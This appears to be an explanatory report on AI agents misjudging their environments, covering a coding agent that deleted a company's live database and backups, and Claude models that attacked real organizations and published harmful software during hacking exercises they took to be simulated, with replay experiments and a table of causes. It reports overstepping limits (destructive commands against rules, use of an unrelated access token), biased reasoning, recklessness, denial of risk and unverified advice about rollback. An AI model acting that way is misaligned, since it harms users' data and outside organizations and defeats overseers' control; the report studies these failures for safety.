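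The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but the volume held the live database and its backups. The agent hadn't checked which environments used the volume or read the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway's system accepted the request without requiring confirmation.

Even a user familiar with Railway's website dashboard could have wrongly expected a grace period for the agent's deletion. Tom's Hardware reported that the same deletion had a 48-hour grace period if a person used the dashboard, but took effect immediately if a program sent the request.

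Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup, which left customers without their recent reservations. But Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway has since added the grace period to requests from programs.

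### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

An agent can also be wrong about which environment it is in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

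An environment's hidden state includes whether it is real. A good simulation returns the same replies as a real system, so an agent can predict every reply correctly and still be wrong about whether its actions affect anyone. In these incidents, however, there was plenty of evidence that the systems were real.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result the original had received, one at a time, and they judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

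That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies whether each result was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The original model ignored the question in 27% of its actions. But in 72%, it described the results as part of the simulation, so it also interpreted much of the same evidence differently from the copies.

Anthropic then tested whether a more accurate belief would have changed the model's actions. Researchers replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the systems were real. With this evidence, the model wrote that the systems might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although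 in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

An agent can have good reason to stop even when it isn't certain that a system is real. If it takes 20 actions, each with an independent 5% chance of affecting a real system, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. When Mythos 5 acknowledged some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases and insisted that there was no risk in 56%.

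An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name. This was partly luck, because in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the systems were real, it stopped every time. It also abandoned the exercise every time if its instructions gave it a way to quit after its assigned target went offline.

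Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. The model attacked much less often in replays with signs that nobody had authorized the attack. Its mistake was about permission, so predicting the target's replies more accurately wouldn't have corrected it.

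In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that claim about the models' beliefs and identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete the task. Anthropic also found that the models had stuck to the exercises they were given and hadn't tried to hide what they did. It believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

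Testing newer models for this problem is difficult because the test is a simulation. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

### Which mistakes would better predictions have prevented?

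The table separates the agents' wrong beliefs from the other causes. The third column is a judgment based on the accounts and, for Anthropic's models, on the replays.

| Incident | Wrong belief | Would a correct belief have prevented the harm? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The new folder existed | Very likely | No check before moving the files |
| Replit, deletion | Unclear | Unclear | Ignored instructions; access to the live database |
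| Replit, recovery | Rollback was impossible | The rollback worked anyway | The agent gave advice without checking the documentation |
| Course platform | `destroy` would remove only duplicates | Very likely | Shared infrastructure; automatic approval |
| PocketOS | The deletion would affect only staging | Probably | Ignored rules; excessive permissions; no confirmation |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Only if the agent was certain | Recklessness; faulty isolation |
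| Internal research model | The internet was simulated | Probably | Biased reasoning; faulty isolation; no way to quit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The real company was part of the exercise | A correct belief about permission might have | Recklessness; faulty isolation |

Several causes combined in the PocketOS incident. The agent probably wouldn't have deleted the volume if it had known that the volume held live data. But its rules also prohibited running destructive commands unless asked, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. It sent the deletion request with an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed deletions. If the token had only allowed managing web addresses, this request would have failed whatever the agent believed.

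Tighter permissions would have been less useful for Gemini CLI, because its task was to move files. Grigorev's agent also needed permission to delete something. Both agents needed to find out what their commands would affect, and could have done so with a simple check.

The agents' own explanations are weak evidence about what caused their actions. The PocketOS agent wrote its "confession" after the deletion, in reply to a question, though Crane treats it as an admission on the record. Anthropic found that such answers depend on how the question is worded. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. The PocketOS agent may have guessed that the deletion was limited to staging, or it may have produced a plausible explanation afterward. Replaying the run with correct information about the volume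 would be a better test.

### How often does this happen?

These incidents can't show how often agents misjudge their environments, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. Suppose that on the same number of tasks, one agent makes 10,000 wrong predictions and another makes 100, and each loses a database ten times. The news would report ten disasters for each, even though the second agent predicts far better and its mistakes are 100 times as likely to be disastrous.

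Most wrong predictions never become news because they do no harm. Agents in the Qwen team's terminal tests often mispredicted what their commands would do, but such mistakes usually do little damage in a container. Incidents also attract more attention when the loss looks permanent. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, although Railway had recovered the data the day after the post was published.

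Anthropic's investigation is unusual in giving totals, but they don't produce a clear rate. Its first search, reported in July, found three incidents in 141,006 test runs where internet access was possible, or one in about 47,000. A later search found four in roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in about 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because that search also covered a huge range of other material, such as training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A more useful rate would count only runs in which a model had real internet access and a reason to leave the exercise.
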